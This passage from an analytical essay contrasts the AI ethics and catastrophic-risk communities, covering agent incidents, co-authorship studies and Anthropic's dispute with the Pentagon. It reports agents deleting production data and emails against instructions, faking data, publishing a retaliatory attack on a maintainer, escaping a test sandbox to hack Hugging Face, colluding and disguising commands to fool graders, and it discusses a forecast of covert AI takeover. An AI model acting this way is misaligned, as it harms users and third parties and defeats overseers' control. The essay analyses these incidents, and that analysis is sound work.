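The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't reverse the deletion, but he recovered the data by hand (Fortune, 2025). The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), nevertheless describes the loss as permanent. It also reports that the agent had invented data to cover up the error.

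When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It also rated its mistake 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophes (Tom's Hardware, *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*). These replies explain very little. A language model asked to account for a disaster will usually produce a plausible apology, and this one had just been wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

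Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began to separate customers' live databases from their development databases, improved its recovery tools and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. The need for such a mode suggests that Lemkin's freeze had been only a request to the agent, which the software did not enforce. Lemkin accepted that every tool has flaws, but asked in a post quoted by The Stack "how could anyone on planet earth use it in production" if it ignored orders.

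Similar reports continued into the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. Its *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that a Claude agent deleted a year of lecture notes when it was supposed to renumber pages. Replit's changes protect its own customers, and other companies seem to be learning the same lesson separately.

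### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is free software that runs on a person's own computer and lets a language model act there with little supervision. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main email inbox and told it to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting messages without doing so. She couldn't stop it from her phone, and wrote that she had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". By early March her post had nearly 10 million views, according to Fortune (2026).

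The likely cause was context compaction. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the agent software condenses older text to make room. Yue's inbox was large, and her instruction to wait for approval seems to have been lost during compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She had also removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find.

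If the compaction account is right, the rule was no longer in the text the model was working from when it deleted the emails, so "ignored her instructions" doesn't mean that the model considered the rule and rejected it. Losing a safety rule when an agent has a lot of text to process is still dangerous, but the fix is to store the rule where the software can't discard it.

Accounts of the damage differ. Dataconomy reported that more than 200 emails were deleted, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reported hundreds, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page describes an attempted deletion. Yue was running free software on her own machine, so there was no seller to offer a refund.

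The Center for AI Safety gave the event one line in its newsletter, saying that Yue had "temporarily lost control" of her agent. That is accurate, and striking given that her job is to keep AI systems under control. But nothing in her account suggests that the agent resisted. She lacked a reliable way to stop it remotely. That is a simpler problem than a system that tries to stay on, though it would matter just as much if the agent were doing something worse than deleting email.

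### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, and helps decide which proposed changes to accept. AI tools had produced a flood of poor proposals, so matplotlib required a human who understood the code to take part in each one. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the account name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the proposal under that rule.

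In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that the agent then looked through his past work, searched the internet for personal information about him, and published a post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". Some details in the post were false. In a post from the same week, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) also says that the account answered the rejection with a link to the attack.

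The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days later. Shambaugh published the operator's statement, which nobody has verified. According to the statement, the agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual computer and could propose code, answer comments and publish to its own website without approval. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

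OpenClaw keeps an agent's character in a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". OpenClaw's default file invites agents to edit it as they go, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

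Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. His best evidence is a record of the account's activity. By his analysis, the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack 8 hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it can't rule out a short message from the operator telling the agent to retaliate.

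The damage was to Shambaugh's reputation. He wrote in a follow-up post that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, and had to withdraw the article. The agent posted an apology. Its operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running until Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down. No AI company could respond as Replit had, because the operator had switched between models from several providers and no provider could see everything the agent was doing.

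Shambaugh makes both communities' arguments. He calls the post "misaligned" behaviour, connects it to Anthropic's blackmail experiments and thinks the appropriate response is "terror". He also wants the law to hold operators liable, make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce the rules. Some people object that such an agent is only playing a character. He replies that this makes no difference to the victim, just as it makes no difference to a homeowner whether a burglar is a career criminal or a beginner.

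### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

The most widely discussed incident of the second half of 2026 began in a test, but it counts as an incident under the OECD's definitions because it harmed an outside company. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. Each agent was meant to work alone on an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but the agents could reach an internal service for installing software, which was connected to the internet.

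Each task told an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck used the installation service to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. About 1,200 of them communicated this way, and 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. They gained extensive control over some of its servers and took a limited amount of private data.

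Most of these agents had already obtained the answers to their tasks by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked, because they had read online that it would check their method as well as their answers. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check the method, so the intrusion didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop them:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who later handled the security problem didn't understand how significant this was.
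- On 4 July heavy use by the agents crashed the installation service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests.
- By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board, and over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face.
- Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the two events a day later.

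OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. In its later tests, models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. The company also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. It locked away the main model involved, paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

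### Warning shot or negligence?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Ajeya Cotra, who worked on an outside investigation by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, felt that it was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Six months earlier, most known cases of cheating had involved single agents tampering with a test. In this incident, more than a thousand agents cooperated on projects that outlasted any one agent's run, and some gave up their own tasks to help the group.

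She thinks that if cooperation and deception increase by as much again, agents may try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they will probably be capable of it within six months. The hidden agents could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models. As the company handed over more of its work, they could gain control of how it builds its next systems without a sudden uprising. By then, governments and armies might depend on those systems too.

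The first part of this is well supported because Cotra had read the agents' messages. The 50 percent figure is an impression and isn't based on a defined scale. Her forecast runs to about the end of February 2027, and if nobody has found a hidden operation by then, that would only partly count against it. An EA Forum post, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, took the more hopeful view that the incident might be the shock politicians needed to act.

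Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked at OpenAI, rejected this reading in Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). She said OpenAI had trained agents to attack software, set them an impossible task in an insecure environment and failed to watch them. She called talk of rogue agents a "convenient framing" because it excuses the company and makes its product look unstoppable. A runaway reaction at a nuclear plant, she pointed out, is evidence of human negligence, not of the plant's intelligence.

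Others also disliked the word "rogue". The computer scientist Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not really run amok, and *Models Don't Go Rogue*, a critical essay from Cybernetic Forests, rejects the word in its title. *The Hugging Face Incident* appeared on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular in the catastrophic-risk community. It grants that the AI was in some sense doing what OpenAI had told it to do, but argues that this is no reason to stop calling it misaligned.

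OpenAI's findings support Khlaaf on monitoring and on the missing safeguards, but give less support to her claim that basic engineering would have "perfectly prevented" the incident. The company had tested the isolated environment, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. A hundredfold reduction, if it had applied evenly to the 700 agents, would still have left about seven joining the attack, and they could have passed on whatever they discovered. This estimate is rough because the agents influenced one another and OpenAI measured the reduction afterwards.

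The agents' behaviour also varied within the same environment. Some read the message board, decided that the attack was unethical and left. Others had doubts until another agent told them to go ahead. Poor security can't explain why some agents refused and others didn't, so a full account has to include what the models had learned. But the effect of ChatGPT's normal safeguards shows that this was only part of the cause.

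Khlaaf attributes the cooperation to companies training agents to work together, and says the messages may imitate the hacker forums in the agents' training data. OpenAI agrees with the first point, believing that training agents to cooperate on permitted tasks led them to cooperate where they shouldn't. A catastrophic-risk researcher would call that misalignment. The two sides disagree less about what caused the cooperation than about who is responsible for it.

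Agents at Anthropic, like those at OpenAI, had reached the internet from supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #79*. Khlaaf could take this as evidence of careless habits across the industry, and Cotra as evidence that such agents are hard to contain.

### *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*

Much of the ethics reading goes back to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues presented at FAccT. They argued that both promoters and critics of AI tend to assume that a system works, accepting the seller's most important claim without checking it, and then debate whether its use is fair, safe or in line with human values. But many systems in use do not work, and their failures hurt people.

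Raji and colleagues sorted the failures into four groups. Some systems attempt an impossible task, such as reading a person's criminality from their face. Some have engineering faults, including missing safety features. Others break down after release, under conditions their developers didn't expect. In the fourth group, the seller has exaggerated or invented what the product can do. Because these are ordinary product failures, existing law on consumer protection, warranties and product liability can deal with many of them, even without agreement on what values an AI should have.

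This account fits the Replit and Yue incidents well, and it explains both without a theory about the agents' goals. Replit's agent could write software but lacked a safety feature that anyone working on a live database would need. Yue's agent lost a rule because the inbox was large.

The Hugging Face attack is a harder test of Raji and colleagues' argument because the technology did work. The agents found unknown flaws in well-defended software and organised themselves to exploit them. A less capable model would have failed its task and harmed nobody. Raji and colleagues were mostly concerned with systems that could do too little, but here greater ability made the failure worse. People who still use their paper to dismiss dangerous capabilities as marketing rely on a premise that no longer holds for the best agents.

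Their central question still applies in a narrower form. A product can be highly capable and still unreliable at what its owner needs, which in OpenAI's case was to measure a skill without attacking anyone. A seller's demonstration that a product can do a task doesn't show that it will do only that task, so the two need separate tests. In July 2026, AI Now Institute researchers applied a similar approach to security and showed that attackers can trick AI agents that check code for threats into running malicious code.

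### Who answers for an agent?

Fortune discussed Yue's post under the label "accountability laundering", a term for using a machine so that no one is held responsible. The four cases differ in how easily this could happen. Replit sold the agent and ran the service that held the database, so Lemkin knew whom to blame. Yue herself had deployed the agent that deleted her email. OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, chose their task and ran them on its own computers, so it can hardly blame anyone else.

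The matplotlib case is the most difficult because the agent harmed a stranger and nobody could identify the person responsible. Shambaugh wrote that whoever deploys an agent is responsible in theory, but that finding out whose computer it is running on is impossible in practice.

The agent's account posted a comment defending its operator. It compared the operator to a boss who corrects an employee after the event, and asked what an operator can do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused. The operator could also have read posts before publication, taken away the agent's access to the website or switched the agent off, and nobody else could have done any of these things as easily.

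OpenAI may face liability sooner. *The Great Misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026) reports that fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its material on the Hugging Face attack. They wrote that the attack showed OpenAI was "unable or unwilling" to ensure its products were safe. They could demand that OpenAI preserve the evidence without choosing between the catastrophic-risk reading, that it was unable, and the ethics reading, that it was unwilling.

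### The matplotlib attack as a chain of causes

The table analyzes the attack on Shambaugh, assuming the operator's account is true. The first two columns give the causes and remedies that each community would tend to stress. Several of these causes and remedies come from Shambaugh. The third column joins them into one chain.

| AI ethics reading | Catastrophic-risk reading | Joint analysis |
|---|---|---|
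| Cause: the operator told an agent to answer people in public and didn't read what it wrote | Cause: a person blocked the agent's task, and it attacked him without an order to do so | **Model behaviour:** a rejection and a mildly combative character file were enough to produce a personal attack |
| Cause: the isolated computer protected the operator's data but nobody else | Cause: the agent could act for days without human approval | **Permissions:** the agent could publish claims about a named person, so nothing stood between the model's text and the public |
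| Remedy: makers of agent software should build in supervision | Remedy: test how models react to obstacles, and stop agents from rewriting their own instructions | **Design:** the rules on conduct were in a file the agent could edit; limits outside that file would hold whatever it contained |
| Remedy: make operators traceable and liable | Remedy: give someone the power to shut down an agent whose owner is absent | **Liability:** the operator paid nothing for inattention; a traceable owner would have had a reason to restrict permissions and read the posts |

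A remedy for one link in the chain can fail because of another. Better-trained models would help, but an operator can choose a model that refuses less. Requiring approval for each post would help only if the operator read the posts, and someone who tells an agent "dont ask me" might approve everything. Liability gives that person a reason to pay attention, but a court may ask whether the operator could have foreseen the attack, which is debatable because the file was fairly mild. Published tests of how agents react to rejection would make it much harder for the next operator to claim that an attack was unforeseeable.

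### Who investigates?

The two communities' proposals for investigating such incidents are also close. METR wants independent investigations that can search a model's training data for earlier signs of the behaviour, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. It would also like experiments that leave out parts of the training data to find which parts caused the problem. Khlaaf wants compulsory audits like those in aviation and nuclear power, by auditors the company doesn't choose. She criticised METR's investigation because OpenAI had supplied the agents' messages and written reasoning but not the system logs.

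One of Cotra's findings strengthens that criticism. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the automated grader, but the same trick could mislead a human reader, so investigators would need the system logs to check what the agents had done.

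## 2025 and 2026: studies of how far apart the two research fields are

METR and Heidy Khlaaf want similar investigations when an AI agent fails, but researchers in the two communities seldom write papers together. Two studies have tried to measure the gap, one by mapping co-authorship and the other by measuring how often papers in each field engage with work in the other field. Both found a wide separation, although their best-known figures are harder to interpret than they look.

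### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety, held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 keywords typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial on 225 papers, the safety keywords matched 41 percent of the papers they should have excluded, and the ethics keywords 56 percent, so Roytburg and Miller used a language model to discard papers whose main topic was neither field. This left 6,442 papers.

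Roytburg and Miller counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed if it had keywords from both. They labelled authors the same way, using all of each person's papers. They kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

In this study, homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, is the share of ties that join two authors with the same label. That share was 83.1 percent. Of the authors, 27 percent were pure safety, 22 percent pure ethics and 51 percent mixed, so random ties would match with a probability of 0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51², or about 38 percent.

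However, the published figures don't seem to treat mixed authors as a separate group. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' ties are with other safety authors, and that 68.2 percent of ethics authors' ties are with other ethics authors. That works out to 2.77 ties within safety and 2.14 within ethics for every tie between the fields. Matching ties are then 4.91 out of 5.91, or 83.1 percent, which leaves no ties for a third group. Roytburg and Miller probably either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. With two groups of similar size, about 50 percent of ties would match by chance. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random and confirmed that the result is still well above chance.

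What the 83.1 percent figure means depends on how the calculation treats mixed authors. If it omits them, the figure covers only the half of the authors who used one field's vocabulary, and leaves out the people most likely to work across both fields. If it assigns them to a side, many of the ties "within one field" involve someone who has written about both. Either way, the figure does not show that four in five researchers have nothing to do with the other field.

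The 51 percent figure also doesn't mean that half of them do joint work. The safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a fairness researcher could be counted as mixed because of one word in one abstract. This is more likely to happen to people who write more papers. Among all 20,690 authors, including those with a single paper, only 18 percent were mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the fields depends on a few people. Their abstract attributes more than 85 percent of the connections to 5 percent of papers, but the detailed results give this figure for authors. Of the shortest co-author chains linking someone in safety to someone in ethics, 88.1 percent include at least one of the best-connected 5 percent of authors. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 percent. When they removed the 200 best-connected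 authors, the figure fell to 50.8 percent with the real labels and 47.5 percent with shuffled ones. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors with many collaborators, and would exist without any divide between safety and ethics.

Their measure of distance gives better evidence of separation. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connects 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if labels made no difference. But such a chain connects only 15.0 percent of ethics–ethics pairs, slightly less than the share of mixed pairs. Safety researchers are the closely connected group, with 23.6 percent of safety–safety pairs linked this way.

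The study covers conference proceedings and leaves out journals, preprints and forums. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they have not passed peer review and often reappear at conferences, so including them would count some papers twice. That is reasonable, but it removes much of what the catastrophic-risk community reads. Anthropic's blackmail tests would count only if one of the twelve conferences had accepted them, and nothing on LessWrong would count. Including this work could make safety researchers look even more insular, or it could reveal contact that never leads to a joint paper. Co-authorship is a demanding test of contact, since people can read, use and argue with each other's work without writing together.

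### Four ways of dealing with the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what AI ethics and safety papers say about each other's field. They took the ethics papers from the FAccT and AIES conferences. Safety has no equivalent conference, so they collected safety papers from an earlier review and from the publications of laboratories and individual researchers, including MIRI, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. These included preprints but not blog posts. The latest version of the study covers 3,555 papers.

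Each paper received two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper addresses the tensions between the fields, and the integration score measures how far it brings their concerns together constructively. Combining the two scores gives four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Typical behaviour | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Pursues one field's questions without discussing the other | 3,392 (95.4%) |
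| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Acknowledges both fields but avoids their disagreements | 72 (2.0%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | States the disagreements and looks for shared work | 59 (1.7%) |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Mainly tries to discredit the other side | 32 (0.9%) |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to score the papers. They checked its scores against human ratings of 272 papers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The final values were 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration, which researchers usually consider substantial agreement.

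The authors revised some of their own ratings before calculating those values. Rereading a paper can correct a careless mistake, but it can also draw a human rater towards the model's answer. The final scores may therefore overstate how well the model would agree with someone reading the papers for the first time.

Three of the groups are so small that even a low error rate could distort their sizes. If the model had wrongly put one in a hundred disengaged papers in the confrontation group, that would be 34 papers, more than the group contains. Errors of this size would not change the finding that most papers ignore the other field, but they could change how the other three groups compare.

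"Disengagement" is also a loaded word for the 95.4 percent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but a paper's text can't show that its authors refused. A researcher who has found a better way to measure bias in loan decisions has no obvious reason to discuss runaway agents. The study also lacks a helpful comparison with how often papers in other pairs of neighbouring fields engage with each other.

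Ethics papers were confrontational more often than safety papers, at 1.48 percent (26 papers) compared with 0.34 percent (6 papers). Part of the difference may come from where people publish. Ethics conferences welcome critiques of powerful institutions, while a safety researcher who thinks ethics work is trivial can write a blog post, which the study excludes, or ignore the work, which the study counts as disengagement. Safety papers were more likely to bridge the two fields, with 38 papers compared with 21.

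Confrontational papers covered the other field's topics nearly as much as coexisting and bridging papers did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh separately sorted the risks and remedies in each paper into ethics and safety lists. Confrontational ethics papers drew 30 percent of their topics from the safety list, compared with 33 to 39 percent for coexisting and bridging papers and 17 percent for disengaged ones. Safety papers showed the same pattern.

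Papers that engage with the other field mostly discuss values and governance. None addresses robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or hostile. These papers mention discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers do, but are less likely to work on methods for reducing it. There are so few papers that none of these differences is statistically significant on its own. If the robustness gap is real, it is a missed opportunity, because robustness failures can have immediate victims, as Summer Yue's deleted emails suggest.

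The fields may still be moving closer together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts year by year and found that the two fields' papers grew more alike, mainly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may have contributed by making scientific prose more uniform.

### What news coverage can add

Few people read conference papers, so news coverage would better show which community's account reaches the public. None of the content analyses below properly compares the two communities' accounts. They measure topics, risks or tone, but do not record whether an article gives the ethics or the catastrophic-risk account of what caused an event, who was to blame and what should follow.

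*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest count of risks. It covers 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, 32.9 percent mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and 7.24 percent mentioned existential risks. An article could fall into several categories, and the language model that sorted them was only moderately accurate.

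*Artificial intelligence in the public debate* (García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues, 2026), a study of six Spanish news outlets from December 2022 to November 2023, seems to contradict this. Of 547 statements about who or what AI put at risk, 27.7 percent concerned civilisation and humanity, slightly more than the 26.5 percent that concerned individuals.

Differences in method could explain much of the gap. García-Orosa and colleagues searched only for passages containing the word "risk", which would capture mentions of "existential risk" but miss reports of a wrongful arrest or a biased hiring tool that didn't use the word. Their study period also included the year of the pause letter and the extinction statement, while the global study included many quieter months. The percentages can't be compared directly either, because the 28 percent is a share of statements about risk and the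 7 percent is a share of articles about harm.

Coverage also appears to vary with an outlet's political leaning. In the global study, existential risks appeared in 9.1 percent of articles in right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent in left-leaning ones. The same three researchers looked more closely at American outlets in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). In covering the safety of AI systems, right-leaning outlets tended to write about extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets tended to write about unreliable products with weak safeguards. The study illustrates this contrast with examples but doesn't count how many articles took each approach. The two emphases resemble the two communities' readings, though the campaigners themselves don't divide along party lines.

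Other studies combine categories that this comparison needs to separate. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, found that North American coverage draws cautionary lessons from AI more often than coverage in China, India or the Middle East. Their category of caution includes ethics, regulation, risk and harm, so an article about biased policing and one about extinction could both count as cautionary. The difference between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 to 5.0 percentage points after they controlled for how negative the articles were. North American news on other subjects was also more negative, so part of its caution about AI may have little to do with the technology.

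Studies of earlier newspaper coverage suggest that neither community dominated it before ChatGPT. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) found that progress and economic consequences were the main frames in Swiss, German, British and American newspapers from late 2020 to late 2022. Ethics was underrepresented, and the study grouped fears of extinction and utopian hopes in one frame. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading American newspapers gave more attention to current uses and effects than to speculative futures in the year to June 2022.

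*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites a study of AI news with a more suitable design. The study proposed four narratives, with existential risk and immediate societal risks as separate categories. Researchers could combine those categories with Entman's questions and apply them to coverage of a single event, such as the Hugging Face attack. Tracking each category's share of coverage over time would also help to test the part of the distraction argument about news space, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not measure.

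### Proposals for shared work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend critical bridging, in which the two fields work together on a shared problem while stating their disagreements openly. They don't ask the fields to merge or agree on moral philosophy. From the 163 papers that engaged with the other field in some way, they identified five problems that suit this approach.

The most promising topic the two fields share is what a test of an AI system can prove. About three-quarters of these papers in each field discuss the evidence behind claims of safety. Ethics researchers point out that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model considers a sentence true may detect something simpler, such as the word "not". The dispute over Anthropic's blackmail tests was also about what a test can prove.

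Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Methods that make a language model less toxic can also bias it against marginalised groups, and making a system both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to map these conflicts and find out who is harmed. Otherwise, a company could improve one safety score while shifting harm to people the score doesn't cover.

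The public release of models raises a similar conflict. Safety researchers worry that criminals could misuse a model that anyone can download, while ethics researchers worry about a few companies controlling access and setting the price. Little technical work has addressed both concerns.

Large groups of interacting AI systems have received even less attention. Only six of the papers discuss them. This gap looks serious given the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents cooperated.

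The last problem is public oversight of companies that are racing each other. Of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields, 13 discuss the knowledge and legal power that overseers need, but only 1 of the 21 bridging ethics papers does. Seven of the 26 confrontational ethics papers discuss these needs, so in this sample ethics researchers mostly offered their ideas about oversight while attacking the safety field and contributed little to joint work.

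Roytburg and Miller make more practical suggestions. They propose a benchmark that requires a model both to resist jailbreaking (being tricked into breaking its rules) and to treat different groups fairly. They also want each field to borrow the other's methods. Tools that safety researchers use to study a model's internal workings could help ethics researchers audit it for bias. Ethics researchers' methods for involving the public in design could help decide which "human values" a supervised system should follow.

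A joint benchmark should report fairness and resistance to jailbreaking separately, because a single score would let a developer make up for unfair results with better resistance to jailbreaking. Developers may also train for a known test, as Anthropic did with its blackmail scenarios.

Roytburg and Miller also want conferences to hold joint sessions, use mixed panels of reviewers, and run workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. Their paper appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was founded to bring the fields together. Even the association's calls for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Compulsory co-authorship would create more ties between the fields, but some of the co-authors might contribute little to the papers.

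The main objection to all these proposals is that cooperation can weaken a demand. If one group wants to ban a product and the other wants to audit it, the audit is easiest to agree on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that bridging the two fields might sometimes dilute regulation and that confrontation may then be more useful. They leave out funding, which could matter a great deal. The catastrophic-risk side has more money, so a joint project might mostly study that side's questions.

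### Catastrophe as an accumulation of smaller harms

Kasirzadeh has also proposed a way to connect the two fields' subjects. On her accumulative account of AI catastrophe, smaller harms can build up and interact until a society can no longer withstand a shock it would once have survived. People often imagine an AI catastrophe instead as one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh present the accumulative account as a way to place today's algorithmic bias and a future loss of control on one continuum of unequal power and declining human agency.

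Suppose years of fake videos have taught people to distrust official announcements, and most electricity companies have replaced their control-room staff with similar AI agents. An attacker finds a flaw that all the agents share and cuts off the power. Few people believe the emergency instructions, and the companies no longer employ enough engineers to restart the grid by hand. None of the earlier changes threatened civilisation on its own, but together they could turn a temporary blackout into a collapse.

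Related ideas have appeared in both literatures. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), which the pause letter cites, describes how existing AI could affect dangers from other sources. It acknowledges that AI could also help people deal with those dangers, and it doesn't estimate whether AI increases or reduces them overall. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that safety research should draw no sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and others, which would make the study of biased policing part of AI safety.

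People in both fields could object to the accumulative account. Someone in AI ethics could say that discrimination is wrong whether or not it contributes to a collapse. If funders judged every harm by its contribution to extinction, they might neglect a serious injustice that affects a small group without destabilising society. Someone who shares Nate Soares's view could object that a fair and resilient society might still lose control of a superintelligent system, so reducing everyday harms would not remove the danger he fears most.

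Evidence is also a problem. Societies live with many serious harms at once, and most don't collapse. Unless we know which harms reinforce each other and how much damage a society can withstand, almost any harm could count as a step towards catastrophe. Researchers could start by searching the incident databases for cases in which one AI failure made another more likely or harder to repair. If such cases turned out to be rare, the idea that these harms could add up to a catastrophe would be much less convincing.

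## 2026: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government declared the company a risk to national security. Catastrophic-risk writers mostly saw a government trying to crush a company for refusing its demand. AI ethics writers asked which military uses Anthropic had already accepted, because the military was reportedly using Claude in its bombing of Iran, and neither limit ruled that out.

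### The contract and its two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Much of the public record of what followed comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

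Both limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them, and it could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered officials to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude its products from defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

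Amodei refused on 26 February and gave a separate reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of anyone. He also argued that current models are not reliable enough for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, thought fully autonomous ones might eventually be critical to national defence, and offered to help make them more reliable.

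As AI improves, Anthropic's objection to surveillance gets stronger because it is about power, but its objection to autonomous weapons would weaken because it is mainly about today's error rates. Anyone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person wants a more permanent rule than the one Anthropic was defending.

### From refusal to designation

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

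OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" clause. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, writing in a personal capacity, said the contract also excluded domestic mass surveillance and the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI close to those it was punishing Anthropic over. But the Center for AI Safety reported that sceptics found the wording on surveillance vague even after OpenAI amended it. One reader told Barak that a shared understanding with the Pentagon would be worth little unless OpenAI could enforce it in court.

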